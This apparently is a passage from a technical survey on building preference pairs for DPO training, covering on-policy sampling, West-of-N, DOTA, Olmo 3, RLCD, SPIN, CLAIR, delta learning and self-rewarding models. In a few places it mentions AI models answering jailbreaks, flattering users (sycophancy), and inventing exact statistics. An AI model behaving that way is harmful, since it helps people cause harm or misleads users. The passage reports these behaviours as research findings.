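Repeated sampling is expensive because the judge has to run throughout training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a cheaper compromise, which is to generate one batch of on-policy responses beforehand and mix it with existing pairs. The Tülu 3 team did this in 2024. Its mixed dataset, in which the trained model supplied an equal share of the responses, gave a better average score than one written entirely by other models. The team chose GPT-4o as the judge partly because it was cheap and fast. The *Yi-Lightning Technical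 Report* (2024), on a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, describes more extensive on-policy sampling. After DPO on a fixed dataset, the model went through two on-policy rounds, in which its newest version wrote 16 responses to each prompt and a reward model formed the pair.

In *3D-Properties* (2024), DPO on maths problems gave results 3 to 4 percentage points higher when both responses came from the trained model than when the chosen response was the dataset's reference solution. Because these were reference solutions, errors in them are unlikely to explain the gap. In *CroCo* (2026), training the multilingual model EuroLLM-9B on its own responses improved it in 10 of 14 settings, while training it on responses from the smaller aya-3B added at most 1.7 points and often nothing. *CroCo* attributes this difference to which model wrote the responses, not to their quality. The aya-3B responses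 did improve aya-3B itself in 11 of 14 settings. Quality could still matter, though, because responses good enough to improve a 3-billion-parameter model may be poor examples for one three times its size.

Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice...?* that on-policy responses are not always better. They used the same small judge to label both the on-policy pairs and the original UltraFeedback pairs, so a difference in judges could not explain the results. They propose that a model needs diverse data when first acquiring a preference and high-quality data when refining it. If so, a model early in post-training may learn more from a varied pool than from its own narrower range of responses.

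### Turning scored responses into a pair

Suppose four responses have scores of 4.5, 4.0, 3.0 and 2.0. Pairing the best with the worst gives a gap of 2.5 points. The widely used DPO version of UltraFeedback pairs the best response with one of the other three at random, as Sun and colleagues describe. In this example, it would pair 4.5 with 4.0 one time in three. A developer can also keep every pair whose scores differ by at least some minimum.

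The choice affects how many labels are wrong. Suppose the judge's error in measuring each gap follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The table shows how often the chosen response would really be the worse one.

| Rule | Gaps between scores | Expected share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | 2.5 | 0.6% |
| Best against a random other | 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5 | 13% |
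| All six pairs | 0.5 to 2.5 | 12% |
| All pairs with a gap of at least 1 | 1.0 to 2.5 | 8% |

Pairing the best response with the worst gives the cleanest labels. But two responses that far apart probably differ in many ways, including length and formatting, and the label doesn't show which difference matters. The model also learns to separate such pairs quickly, after which their contribution to the DPO gradient shrinks. Requiring a minimum score gap wastes some responses that the developer has already paid to generate and judge. If four responses scored 4.5, 4.5, 4.0 and 4.0, for example, a minimum gap of 1 would leave no pairs.

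### West-of-N: the best and worst of 64

In *West-of-N*, whose name combines "best-of-N" and "worst-of-N", Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) applied the best-against-worst rule to 64 responses per prompt. They wanted to improve the reward model for reinforcement learning, while other researchers were using the same kind of pair for DPO.

The method starts with some labelled pairs, from people or from a model, and trains a preference model on them. The language model then writes N responses to each new prompt. From these, the preference model picks as a new pair the two responses for which it is most confident that one beats the other. Finally, a new reward model trains on equal numbers of old and new pairs. Comparing every pair among 64 responses would take 2,016 comparisons, so Pace and colleagues used a knockout tournament, which takes 94. It starts with 32 random matches, then runs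 one bracket among the winners to find the best response and another among the losers to find the worst.

They also prove a lower bound on the probability that the label is correct. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest error in the probability that the preference model gives to any pair. If some possible pair has a certain winner, then as N grows without limit, the label is correct with probability at least $1 - 2\epsilon$. The bound subtracts $2\epsilon$ because the model may overestimate the winner's probability by up to $\epsilon$ in the pair it picked and underestimate it by up to $\epsilon$ in the pair with the certain winner. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.05, at least 90% of labels are right. The guarantee is weak in practice because a single badly misjudged pair makes $\epsilon$ large.

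Pace and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on half of the human labels from OpenAI's 2020 project on summarising Reddit posts, then added new pairs in different ways. They tested each resulting reward model by having it pick the best of 64 summaries and having a separate model compare that pick with a single ordinary summary.

| Training data for the reward model | Agreement with new human labels | Win rate of its pick |
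|---|---|---|
| Half of the human pairs | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| The same, plus pairs from two samples | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| The same, plus best against random | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| The same, plus best against worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

With only two samples, the preference model must label even pairs whose responses it can hardly tell apart, and its mistakes made the new reward model slightly worse. Pairing the best and worst responses from a larger set helped about as much as adding the other half of the human labels, or more. That comparison favours West-of-N because its pairs were on-policy, while the human labellers had compared summaries that other models might have written. The gains were smaller where the first preference model was less accurate. Dropping the pairs that the preference model was least confident about helped further, as did dropping pairs whose responses the language model was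 least likely to generate.

Sampling more responses gives the preference model more chances to pick one it overrates. Pace and colleagues saw no sign of this with up to 64 responses, but the returns diminish. If a model's scores follow a bell curve, the average gap between the best and worst responses is about 2.1 standard deviations with 4 responses and about 4.7 with 64, so sampling 16 times as many responses only slightly more than doubles the gap.

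### Choosing prompts before paying for responses

Many selection methods generate responses to every prompt and then discard most of the pairs. *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DOTA, which tries to choose the prompts beforehand. DOTA looks for pairs with high preference perplexity, which is the log-probability of the rejected response under the trained model minus that of the chosen one. If these are −110 and −120, the preference perplexity is 10, and the model is much more likely to write the rejected response than the chosen one.

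Preference perplexity costs almost nothing to compute, but only once the responses exist. DOTA therefore estimates it for groups of similar prompts. It first generates pairs for 3% of the prompts and uses them to adjust its measure of similarity, so that prompts in the same group should lead to similar pairs. It then repeatedly samples prompts from the group $j$ with the highest score

$$\text{QS}_j = \overline{\text{PFP}}_j + \alpha \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln \sum_k T_k}{T_j + 1}},$$

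where $\overline{\text{PFP}}_j$ is the group's average preference perplexity so far and $T_j$ is the number of times DOTA has sampled it. The second term is a bonus for neglected groups, and its weight $\alpha$ shrinks as sampling goes on. When DOTA has pairs for 30% of the prompts, the model trains on them and the next of three rounds begins. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B.

| Prompts used | Compute (10¹⁸ operations) | Average on nine tests with fixed answers | Average on four open-ended tests |
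|---|---|---|---|
| Random 30% | 5.82 | 39.25 | 57.21 |
| DOTA's 30% | 5.97 | 42.79 | 61.88 |
| All | 19.80 | 42.43 | 61.95 |

DOTA matched the full dataset with less than a third of the computation, and it came close on two Qwen3 models. The theory behind it is less convincing. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that pairs with high preference perplexity produce the largest updates. But at the start of each round the model is identical to its reference copy, so DPO gives every pair the same weight. Longer responses also have lower log-probabilities, so the measure probably favours pairs in which the chosen response is longer. Finally, grouping prompts without the adjustment step has the same reported results as random selection on all three models, so it is hard to tell how much that step contributes.

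*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) tested a different rule, with less success. The rule selects the prompts on which the model is least certain, then the pairs with the widest gap in the reward implied by DPO. For models of up to 7 billion parameters, this gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random selection, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. With one of the judges, random selection lowered that model's scores on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points because some runs collapsed, while the selected pairs caused no drop. The two papers tested different rules, so both results could be right, but so far only DOTA's own team has shown its advantage.

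### How Olmo 3 widened the gap

The Olmo 3 team began by updating the UltraFeedback method it had used for the previous generation, OLMo 2. It replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and brought in newer generators. The new data gave an average of 55.4 on nine benchmarks, compared with 55.5 for the OLMo 2 data. The chat score rose from 35.2 to 47.5, but several other scores fell, including those for reasoning and instruction-following.

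The team suspects that the new generators were all too good, so the chosen and rejected responses hardly differed. To make the rejected responses worse, it required two of the four responses to each prompt to come from weaker models, such as Qwen3 0.6B. Random sampling would have included two or more weak models only about a third of the time. The team always used the lowest-rated response as the rejected one. It also tried delta pairs, which it labelled by model size, as it did for its reasoning model.

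| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2 data | 55.5 |
| New judge and generators | 55.4 |
| The same, with two weak generators per prompt | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst response rejected | 57.4 |
| Delta pairs only | 57.6 |
| Delta pairs and judged pairs | 60.4 |

Combining delta pairs with judged pairs gave the best average, but most of the gain comes from one benchmark. On BigBench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, the combination scored 66.9, compared with 49.5 for delta pairs and 53.6 for the best judged pairs. Without that benchmark, the combination's lead over delta pairs alone shrinks from 2.8 points to 1.0. In early tests, GPT-4.1 gave better results as the judge than GPT-5.

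Olmo 3 was not among the generators, so these gains came without on-policy responses. The ablations do not include an on-policy version, so it is unclear whether one would have done even better.

Both kinds of pair had a length problem, because judges tend to favour longer responses and larger models tend to write them. In a fifth of the judged pairs, the chosen response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one, and for delta pairs the figure was 564. In the chat and multi-turn data, the team kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. It also used a form of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the length of the response, so that the margin becomes

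$$\beta\left[\frac{\rho(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\rho(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right].$$

Averaging per token prevents a response from gaining a larger margin just by having more tokens. These averages are much smaller than totals, so the team set $\beta$ to 5 instead of the usual 0.1.

Limiting the length differences lowered scores on maths tests, where longer answers help, but the team almost always preferred the more concise model when trying the models out. That model also scored better after reinforcement learning. The team thinks it made better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed for each response.

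In tests with delta pairs, scores for chat and logic puzzles stopped improving at about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then began to fall, while scores for competition maths were still rising at that point. The team therefore tried several dataset sizes, as well as several learning rates, and chose among the resulting models.

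## Pairs labelled by how they were made

The Olmo 3 team labels its delta pairs by model size. Developers can also set the label in advance by giving one model two opposed prompts, pairing an existing text with the model's own attempt, having a stronger model correct a response, or deliberately damaging a good response. Each method relies on an assumption about which response will be better. Because the two responses are produced in different ways, they may also differ consistently in length or formatting, and DPO trains on these differences as well as on quality.

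### Opposed prompts and deliberate flaws

In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) had one model answer the same conversation twice. For a harmlessness dataset, a short note in one prompt described the reply as harmless, and a note in the other described it as harmful. The reply to the "harmless" prompt became the chosen response. They changed as few words as possible between the two prompts so that the replies would differ mainly in harmlessness.

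The alternative, used in Constitutional AI, is to have a judge choose between two responses to the same prompt, but these are often about equally good or bad. In one example, a user wants to make a damaging claim about someone. Both responses to the same prompt helped the user do it, yet the judge gave one a 58% chance of being better. The opposed prompts produced one response that warned against the claim and one that encouraged it.

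Yang and colleagues made both kinds of pair with 7B and 30B LLaMA models and trained a reward model on each set. They then used each reward model to train the 7B model with reinforcement learning. They also tried a hybrid in which the judge labelled the responses from the opposed prompts. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model trained with RLCD.

| Task | Against judged pairs (7B) | Against judged pairs (30B) | Against the hybrid (7B) | Against the hybrid (30B) |
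|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 84.8% | 60.3% | 86.0% | 54.6% |
| Helpfulness | 85.4% | 47.8% | 86.3% | 47.3% |
| Story outlines | 78.5% | 35.9% | 88.8% | 36.4% |

At 7B, the prompt was a far better source of labels than the judge. At 30B, most of that advantage had disappeared, although human raters still scored RLCD at least as high as the judged pairs on every task. The 7B judge was also a poor baseline. A reward model trained on its harmlessness labels agreed with human choices only 35.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and RLCD's own reward model agreed only 52.4% of the time. A small model can apparently write a bad response on request even when it can't reliably recognise one, but that is a weak argument for using opposed prompts when a developer has a good judge.

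RLCD's rejected responses are deliberately flawed. A developer can also ask for one particular flaw, such as ignoring a word limit, or corrupt a good response by changing a number or deleting a step. A corrupted copy has a nearly certain label and isolates a single fault, but it is off-policy, so the trained model may never make that mistake. Asking for a bad response can also fail, because the model may still give a useful answer. Code is the easiest to check, since a program can confirm that the damaged version fails its tests.

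### SPIN: existing text over the model's own

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, turn a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) dataset into preference pairs, a method they call SPIN. The dataset's response is chosen, and the model's own response to the same prompt is rejected. Write $y$ for the dataset's response, $y'$ for the model's, and $\pi_t$ for the model at the start of round $t$. The objective is

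$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right)\right], \qquad \ell(z) = \log(1 + e^{-z}).$$

Since $\log(1+e^{-z})$ equals $-\log\sigma(z)$, this is the DPO loss with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. Unlike DPO, SPIN runs in rounds. After each round, the updated model generates new rejected responses and becomes the new reference model.

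The process reaches a natural stopping point when the model's responses follow the same distribution as the dataset's. At that point $y$ and $y'$ are interchangeable, so the quantity inside $\ell$ averages zero for any update. Because $\ell$ is convex, the average loss cannot then fall below $\ell(0) = \log 2$, which an unchanged model already achieves. Chen and colleagues also prove the converse, that if the two distributions differ, the loss can still fall for a suitable $\lambda$.

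They work out where one fully optimised round would take the model:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

Suppose 80% of the dataset's responses to a prompt admit uncertainty, but only 20% of the model's do. One round raises the model's share to 50% with $\lambda = 2$, to 80% with $\lambda = 1$, and to 98% with $\lambda = 0.5$, which overshoots the dataset's share.

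Chen and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model already trained with SFT on the dataset, UltraChat200k. When the model was asked how people in Southampton commute, it gave invented, exact percentages for cars, public transport, bikes and walking. The dataset's response said it had no current data and named buses as the usual choice. After one round, the model gave a general description without invented percentages.

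Over four rounds of SPIN, the model's average on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, with 2.66 points of the gain coming in the first round. More SFT on the same dataset added less than a point. After one round, the SPIN model matched a model trained with DPO on about 62,000 UltraFeedback pairs, and after two it scored higher.

The chosen text comes from UltraChat, whose dialogues were produced by OpenAI's models, although Chen and colleagues describe it as human. Their model was therefore catching up with stronger models. The dataset also limits how much a model can improve, as they acknowledge. Once a model writes better than its dataset, SPIN's labels are wrong, and further rounds make the model worse.

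### CLAIR: a corrected response over the original

The two responses in a SPIN pair may have nothing in common except the prompt. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) introduced Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), which produces pairs of similar responses. A stronger model revises a response, changing as little as it can, and the revision becomes the chosen response. If the original gets one step of a calculation wrong, the revision fixes that step and whatever depends on it.

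Making one response by editing the other concentrates the training signal. Up to the first changed word, both responses have the same tokens in the same context, so those tokens contribute equally to both log-ratios and cancel out of the DPO margin. A shared opening or layout also cannot predict the label. If the model being trained wrote the original, the rejected response is also on-policy.

CLAIR pairs improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct more than three comparable preference datasets did. The method assumes that the reviser's changes are improvements. If the reviser tends to add caveats or headings, those additions will always be in the chosen response.

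### Writing a prompt to fit the failure

A response can be wrong for one prompt and right for another. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, use such responses in both roles. One of their prompts asks which country has the world's largest clock, and requires an answer in Ukrainian with certain English words in fixed places. The model wrote a coherent answer in Ukrainian about the world's largest country. A teacher model then wrote a new prompt that this answer would satisfy, which gives two pairs:

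| Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Which country has the largest clock? | Saudi Arabia, with details of the clock | Russia, with its area |
| What is the largest country by area? | Russia, with its area | Saudi Arabia, with details of the clock |

Most of the failures were less dramatic, such as the wrong number of paragraphs or a missing keyword.

The procedure starts with 2,000 prompts whose requirements can mostly be checked one at a time. The model being trained, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, answers each prompt three times, and the developers look for responses that meet some requirements but not all. The teacher, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes a hint about what went wrong, and Qwen uses it to write a correction. A correction that meets every requirement forms an ordinary pair with the failed response, which gave 1,443 pairs.

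For failures that are truthful, safe and complete, the teacher also writes the new prompt. A separate teacher call then checks that the failed response is better under that prompt, so this method uses a judge as a filter. The filter accepted 282 of 316 candidates. When people checked 200 similar cases without seeing the labels, the majority judgment matched the reversed label in 99% of them.

The reversed pairs are meant to stop DPO from making a response less likely under every prompt because it was wrong under one. To test this, Wang and colleagues compared the per-token log-ratios that DPO treats as rewards on 146 new pairs of responses. After training on ordinary pairs alone, the model ranked the failed response higher under its new prompt in only 6.8% of cases. Adding the reversed pairs raised this to 62.3%, and the model still ranked the correction higher under the original prompt every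 time. Reversing requirements mechanically, without working out what the failed response had achieved, gave only 32.9%. But even with the reversed pairs, the average margin under the new prompts was barely above zero, so the model had only just learned to change its ranking with the prompt.

The effect on benchmarks was smaller. In the third turn of multilingual conversations, training on ordinary pairs lowered the instruction-following score from 69.5 to 66.1, while training on the combined set raised it to 70.5. On the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, the combined set beat ordinary pairs by 2.9 points in the main run, but by an average of only 1.0 over three runs.

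Reversed pairs also make shortcuts less reliable. If every correction had a feature that every failed response lacked, such as a closing summary, that feature alone would predict every label in the ordinary pairs but only 1,443 of 1,725 (84%) in the combined set.

### Delta learning: weak responses for a stronger model

SPIN and CLAIR need chosen responses that are better than the model's own. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can improve by training on pairs whose chosen response is no better than what it already writes, as long as that response is better than the rejected one. SFT on the same chosen responses would not help and might do harm.

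Geng and colleagues first tested the idea on the number of sections in a response, which is easy to count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct produced an average of 5.9 sections per response when asked to include bold section headings. Geng and colleagues trained it on responses with only two or three.

| Training | Sections per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 sections chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
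| DPO, 2 sections chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

SFT reduced the model's number of sections towards three. DPO pushed it far beyond anything in the data, until it bolded almost every word, because the pairs set a direction for the change but no limit on it.

A more realistic test used UltraFeedback without responses from models ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The stronger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks before training. SFT on the remaining chosen responses lowered that average to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5.

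### Why the gap can be enough

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the claim for a much simpler learner, a logistic regression that sorts points $x$ into two classes. A vector $\theta^*$ defines the correct labels, and each model is also a vector, which is more accurate the smaller its angle to $\theta^*$. The student $\theta_0$ learns to prefer the labels of one teacher, $\theta_c$, over those of a weaker teacher, $\theta_r$.

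If the teachers give a point the labels $y_c$ and $y_r$, each 0 or 1, the update is proportional to

$$(y_c - \sigma(\theta \cdot x))\,x - (y_r - \sigma(\theta \cdot x))\,x = (y_c - y_r)\,x.$$

The student's own prediction cancels. Points on which the teachers agree contribute nothing, even if both are wrong. Averaged over points drawn from a standard bell curve in every dimension, the update points along

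$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}.$$

Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles that the student, the chosen teacher and the rejected teacher make with $\theta^*$. The component of $v$ along $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive whenever the chosen teacher is better than the rejected one, even if both are worse than the student.

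The rest of $v$ is noise from the teachers' mistakes. It does harm when it reinforces the student's own mistakes. Training helps at first if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 N,$$

where $N$ measures the overlap between the student's errors and the noise in $v$. In a space with many dimensions, two randomly chosen directions are almost perpendicular, so $N$ is usually close to zero. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of teacher pairs will improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

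Training has to stop in time, though. In this example the three cosines are about 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31. A student that kept following $v$ would eventually point along $v$. If the teachers' errors are unrelated, that direction is only about 57% accurate, which is worse than either teacher.

The proof also requires that the teachers' errors are not systematically related to the student's. Two teacher models from the same family, trained on similar data, may well share tendencies with each other and with the student, and whether this matters has to be tested empirically.

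### The test on Tülu 3

The main experiment replaced the preference data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the version of Tülu 3 before preference training. The original recipe used models with up to 72 billion parameters, and its GPT-4o ratings cost roughly $10,000. Geng and colleagues used the same prompts but took every chosen response from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Generating the responses took about 6% of the original computation, and no judge rated them.

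| Model or preference data | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B (wrote the rejected responses) | 45.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B (wrote the chosen responses) | 57.5 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT before preference training | 57.2 |
| + Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| + Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| + Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| + original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 |

The weak pairs finished 0.4 points ahead of the original recipe, which amounts to a tie. Geng and colleagues reported the best of five random seeds, following the Tülu 3 team's practice, and without AlpacaEval 2 both datasets average 66.1. Matching the original recipe is still striking, because the model that wrote the chosen responses was no stronger than the one being trained. The approach also worked on OLMo-2-7B-SFT, where the weak pairs scored 55.0 and the original data 54.8.

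Labelling pairs by model size worked well as a substitute for using a judge. GPT-4o's labels matched the size-based labels on 80.5% of the pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels gave a score of 62.9, slightly lower than training on the size-based labels.

To see how large the gap should be, Geng and colleagues built datasets from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Scores after training rose as the rating gap widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the trained model worse. In both cases, DPO lowered the probability of the chosen responses as well as the rejected ones. Geng and colleagues suspect this does most damage when both responses are much better than the trained model's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour.

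Some qualities do not improve with model size, so size is a poor guide to them. Qwen 2.5 3B, for example, is easier to jailbreak (trick into answering harmful requests) than the 1.5B model. After training on data from this pair of models, Tülu's average resistance to jailbreaks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. The original data also lowered it, to 79.1, so the pair accounts for only part of the drop. Sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user, raises the same problem.

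### What else separates two generators

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point to a weakness in using the same two models for every prompt. Any pattern more common in one model's responses than in the other's becomes a clue to the label.

Take a spurious feature that a response either has or lacks, such as a bullet list. Let $p_c$ be the share of chosen responses that have it and $p_r$ the share of rejected ones. Now try to guess which response in each pair is the chosen one by looking only for the feature. If just one response has it, pick that one. If both or neither do, toss a coin. When the two models write independently, the guess is right with probability

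$$\underbrace{p_c(1-p_r)}_{\text{only the chosen has it}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\underbrace{p_c p_r}_{\text{both}} + \underbrace{(1-p_c)(1-p_r)}_{\text{neither}}\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_c - p_r).$$

If the feature is more common in rejected responses, picking the response without it works equally well, so the general result is

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

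Suppose the larger model, whose responses are labelled as chosen, uses bullet lists in 90% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%. Picking the response with a list, and guessing at random when both or neither have one, would then identify the chosen response in 80% of pairs. Only the chosen response has a list in 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of pairs. Both or neither have one in 27% + 7% = 34%, and half of the guesses on those pairs are right, which adds 17%.

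The result does not depend on the independence assumption, which looks doubtful because a prompt that asks for a list will lead both models to use bullets. The accuracy is always one half plus half the difference between the share of pairs in which only the chosen response has the feature and the share in which only the rejected one does. That difference equals $p_c - p_r$ however the two responses are related.

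More data from the same two models does not help, because the rates stay the same. Averages can also hide the problem. If the larger model uses headings in 90% of its maths answers and 30% of its coding answers, and the smaller model does the reverse, both use them 60% of the time when the two subjects are equally common. Headings then predict the labels with only 50% accuracy across the whole dataset, but with 80% accuracy within each subject. The trained model receives the prompt, so it can learn a different shortcut for each subject.

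With many generators, the model that uses more bullets will sometimes write the chosen response and sometimes the rejected one. The relevant quantity is then the average of $p_c - p_r$ over all pairings, where positive and negative gaps partly cancel unless better models generally use more bullets. The formula also applies to judged pairs, since a judge that scores bulleted responses higher will make $p_c$ higher than $p_r$.

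### The test on OLMo 2

Curci and colleagues took the preference dataset for OLMo 2 1B, in which a judge had ranked responses from many models, and kept only the prompts. They then generated new responses with five pairs of models and trained OLMo2-1B-SFT on each version. The table gives the average change on four benchmarks and how often the chosen response was longer.

| Preference data | Change in score | Chosen response longer |
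|---|---|---|
| Original: many models and a judge | +4.80 | 55% |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | +0.67 | 81% |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | +0.46 | 82% |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | −0.44 | 44% |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | −0.53 | 87% |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | −0.88 | 48% |
| Average of the five single pairs | −0.14 | |

Length cannot be the whole explanation, because the OLMo 2 pairs had almost no length bias and still lowered the score, while the heavily biased Qwen3 pairs raised it slightly. Curci and colleagues therefore looked at formatting in answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They gave a simple classifier 11 features, such as bold text and numbered lists. It would rank a randomly drawn chosen response above a randomly drawn rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% of the time for another.

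The training results are consistent with models learning a shortcut. Models trained on single pairs learned to tell chosen from rejected responses much more accurately than models trained on the original data, but their benchmark scores did not improve to match. This evidence is indirect because nobody removed the formatting differences and trained again, and because the original data differs from the single pairs in having a judge as well as more generators.

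In a further experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of the number of generators, Curci and colleagues mixed seven of the models from the single pairs, still without a judge. They also built a larger mix of nine mostly different models, using benchmark scores to decide which response to mark as chosen because model size is an unreliable guide across model families.

| Trained model | Average single pair | Mix of seven | Mix of nine | Original data |
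|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Each mix beat the average single pair on three of the four models. But on the three smaller models, even the mix of nine closed at most about two-fifths of the gap to the original data. Part of the advantage of the mix of nine over the mix of seven may come from which two models were added rather than from the larger number. Variety helps, but most of the original dataset's advantage must come from something else, and the judge is the obvious candidate.

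### What could reconcile the two papers

The choice of benchmarks does not explain the disagreement, because Geng and colleagues' best pair still raised Tülu-3-8B-SFT by about 9 points on average on instruction-following, truthfulness and the two kinds of maths test that both papers used. Choosing the best of five seeds could hardly account for a gain that large. Curci and colleagues also tuned the training settings for each dataset, trying lower learning rates when the single pairs did badly.

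The trained models are a more likely cause. Geng and colleagues' main tests used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that had been through SFT but no preference training. Curci and colleagues' only model at that stage had 1 billion parameters. Their larger models were finished chat models with less to gain, and even the original data improved Mistral-7B by only half a point. A larger model that has had only SFT may be better at picking up differences in quality, though neither paper tests this.

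The generators' strength relative to the trained model may matter too. In Geng and colleagues' best pair, the rejected responses came from a model much weaker than Tülu-3-8B-SFT. In the three pairs that lowered OLMo2-1B-SFT's score, they came from models much stronger than it. OLMo2-1B-SFT scored 51.9 on GSM8K, compared with 67.5 for OLMo2-1B-Instruct and 79.5 for Gemma 2 9B. OLMo2-1B-Instruct is the finished version of OLMo2-1B-SFT, so DPO was pushing the model away from an improved version of itself. Geng and colleagues saw similar damage with their 72B pairs. However, rejecting a stronger model's responses does not always lower the score. Pairing OLMo 2 32B with 1B gave Qwen2-1.5B its largest gain from any single pair, 1.32 points, although OLMo 2 1B was better at maths than Qwen2-1.5B.

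Both results also fit the view that DPO amplifies whatever consistently separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones. Geng and colleagues' experiment with bold headings shows how strong this effect can be when the consistent difference is formatting. If two generators differ mainly in correctness, the same process improves the model. Their Qwen 2.5 pair may have had unusually few other differences. At least it did not favour longer responses, since the chosen ones averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 777. But the small model sometimes repeated itself until it hit the length limit, which inflates the rejected average, and the paper does not report how well formatting predicted the labels.

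Training Tülu-3-8B-SFT on Curci and colleagues' pairs, and OLMo2-1B-SFT on the Qwen 2.5 pair, would show whether the generators or the trained model caused the difference. A developer can run a check that takes less compute before any training by counting how often each feature appears in the chosen and rejected responses for each subject, then putting the two rates into the formula.

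## Models that judge their own responses

A judged dataset normally needs a generator, a judge and a model to train, but one model can fill all three roles. It writes several responses to each prompt, scores them and trains with DPO on the resulting pairs. The updated model then repeats the process. This keeps every response on-policy and avoids the cost of a stronger judge, and the labels may improve as the model does. But the loop receives no outside judgement of quality once it is running, so it can work only if the model recognises good responses more reliably than it writes them.

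### Self-rewarding, round by round

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) built this loop around Llama 2 70B. They began with SFT on 3,200 highly ranked responses and 1,630 examples of judging, both from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. The human rankings came without scores or explanations, so a model wrote both for the judging examples, and the researchers kept those in which its scores matched the human order.

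The scoring prompt awards up to five points, one at a time. A response earns a point for each of the following:

- relevance to the question
- covering a substantial part of it
- answering its basic elements in a useful way
- being clear, well organised and written as an AI assistant would write it
- showing expert knowledge without extraneous information

The judge writes a justification of up to 100 words and then gives the total score. Before any training on judging examples, the model's scores matched the human ranking on 65.1% of pairs with this prompt, but on only 26.6% with a prompt that described five levels of quality and asked the model to pick one.

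Yuan and colleagues count SFT as the first of their three rounds. In each later round, a separate chat model wrote new prompts. The model being trained wrote four responses to each prompt and scored every response three times. The responses with the highest and lowest average scores formed the pair, unless they tied.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Average response length (characters) | Agreement with human order | GSM8K (maths) |
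|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT without judging examples | – | – | 65.1% | 50.7 |
| Round 1: SFT with judging examples | 9.9% | 1,092 | 78.7% | 60.3 |
| Round 2: DPO on 3,964 pairs | 15.4% | 1,552 | 80.4% | 59.3 |
| Round 3: DPO on 6,942 pairs | 20.4% | 2,552 | 81.7% | 57.7 |

The win rate doubled, but so did the length of the responses, and GPT-4, which judged them, may favour longer ones. Three of the researchers also preferred responses from the later rounds when they compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model wrote them. This gives the result some support, though the sample is small.

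The evidence that training on its own pairs made the model a better judge is a gain of 3 percentage points, after the human-ranked examples had already added 13.6. The training did not help with maths, which Yuan and colleagues attribute partly to seed prompts that involved little reasoning. They suggest that the loop mainly helps a model use what it already knows.

### When judging is easier than writing

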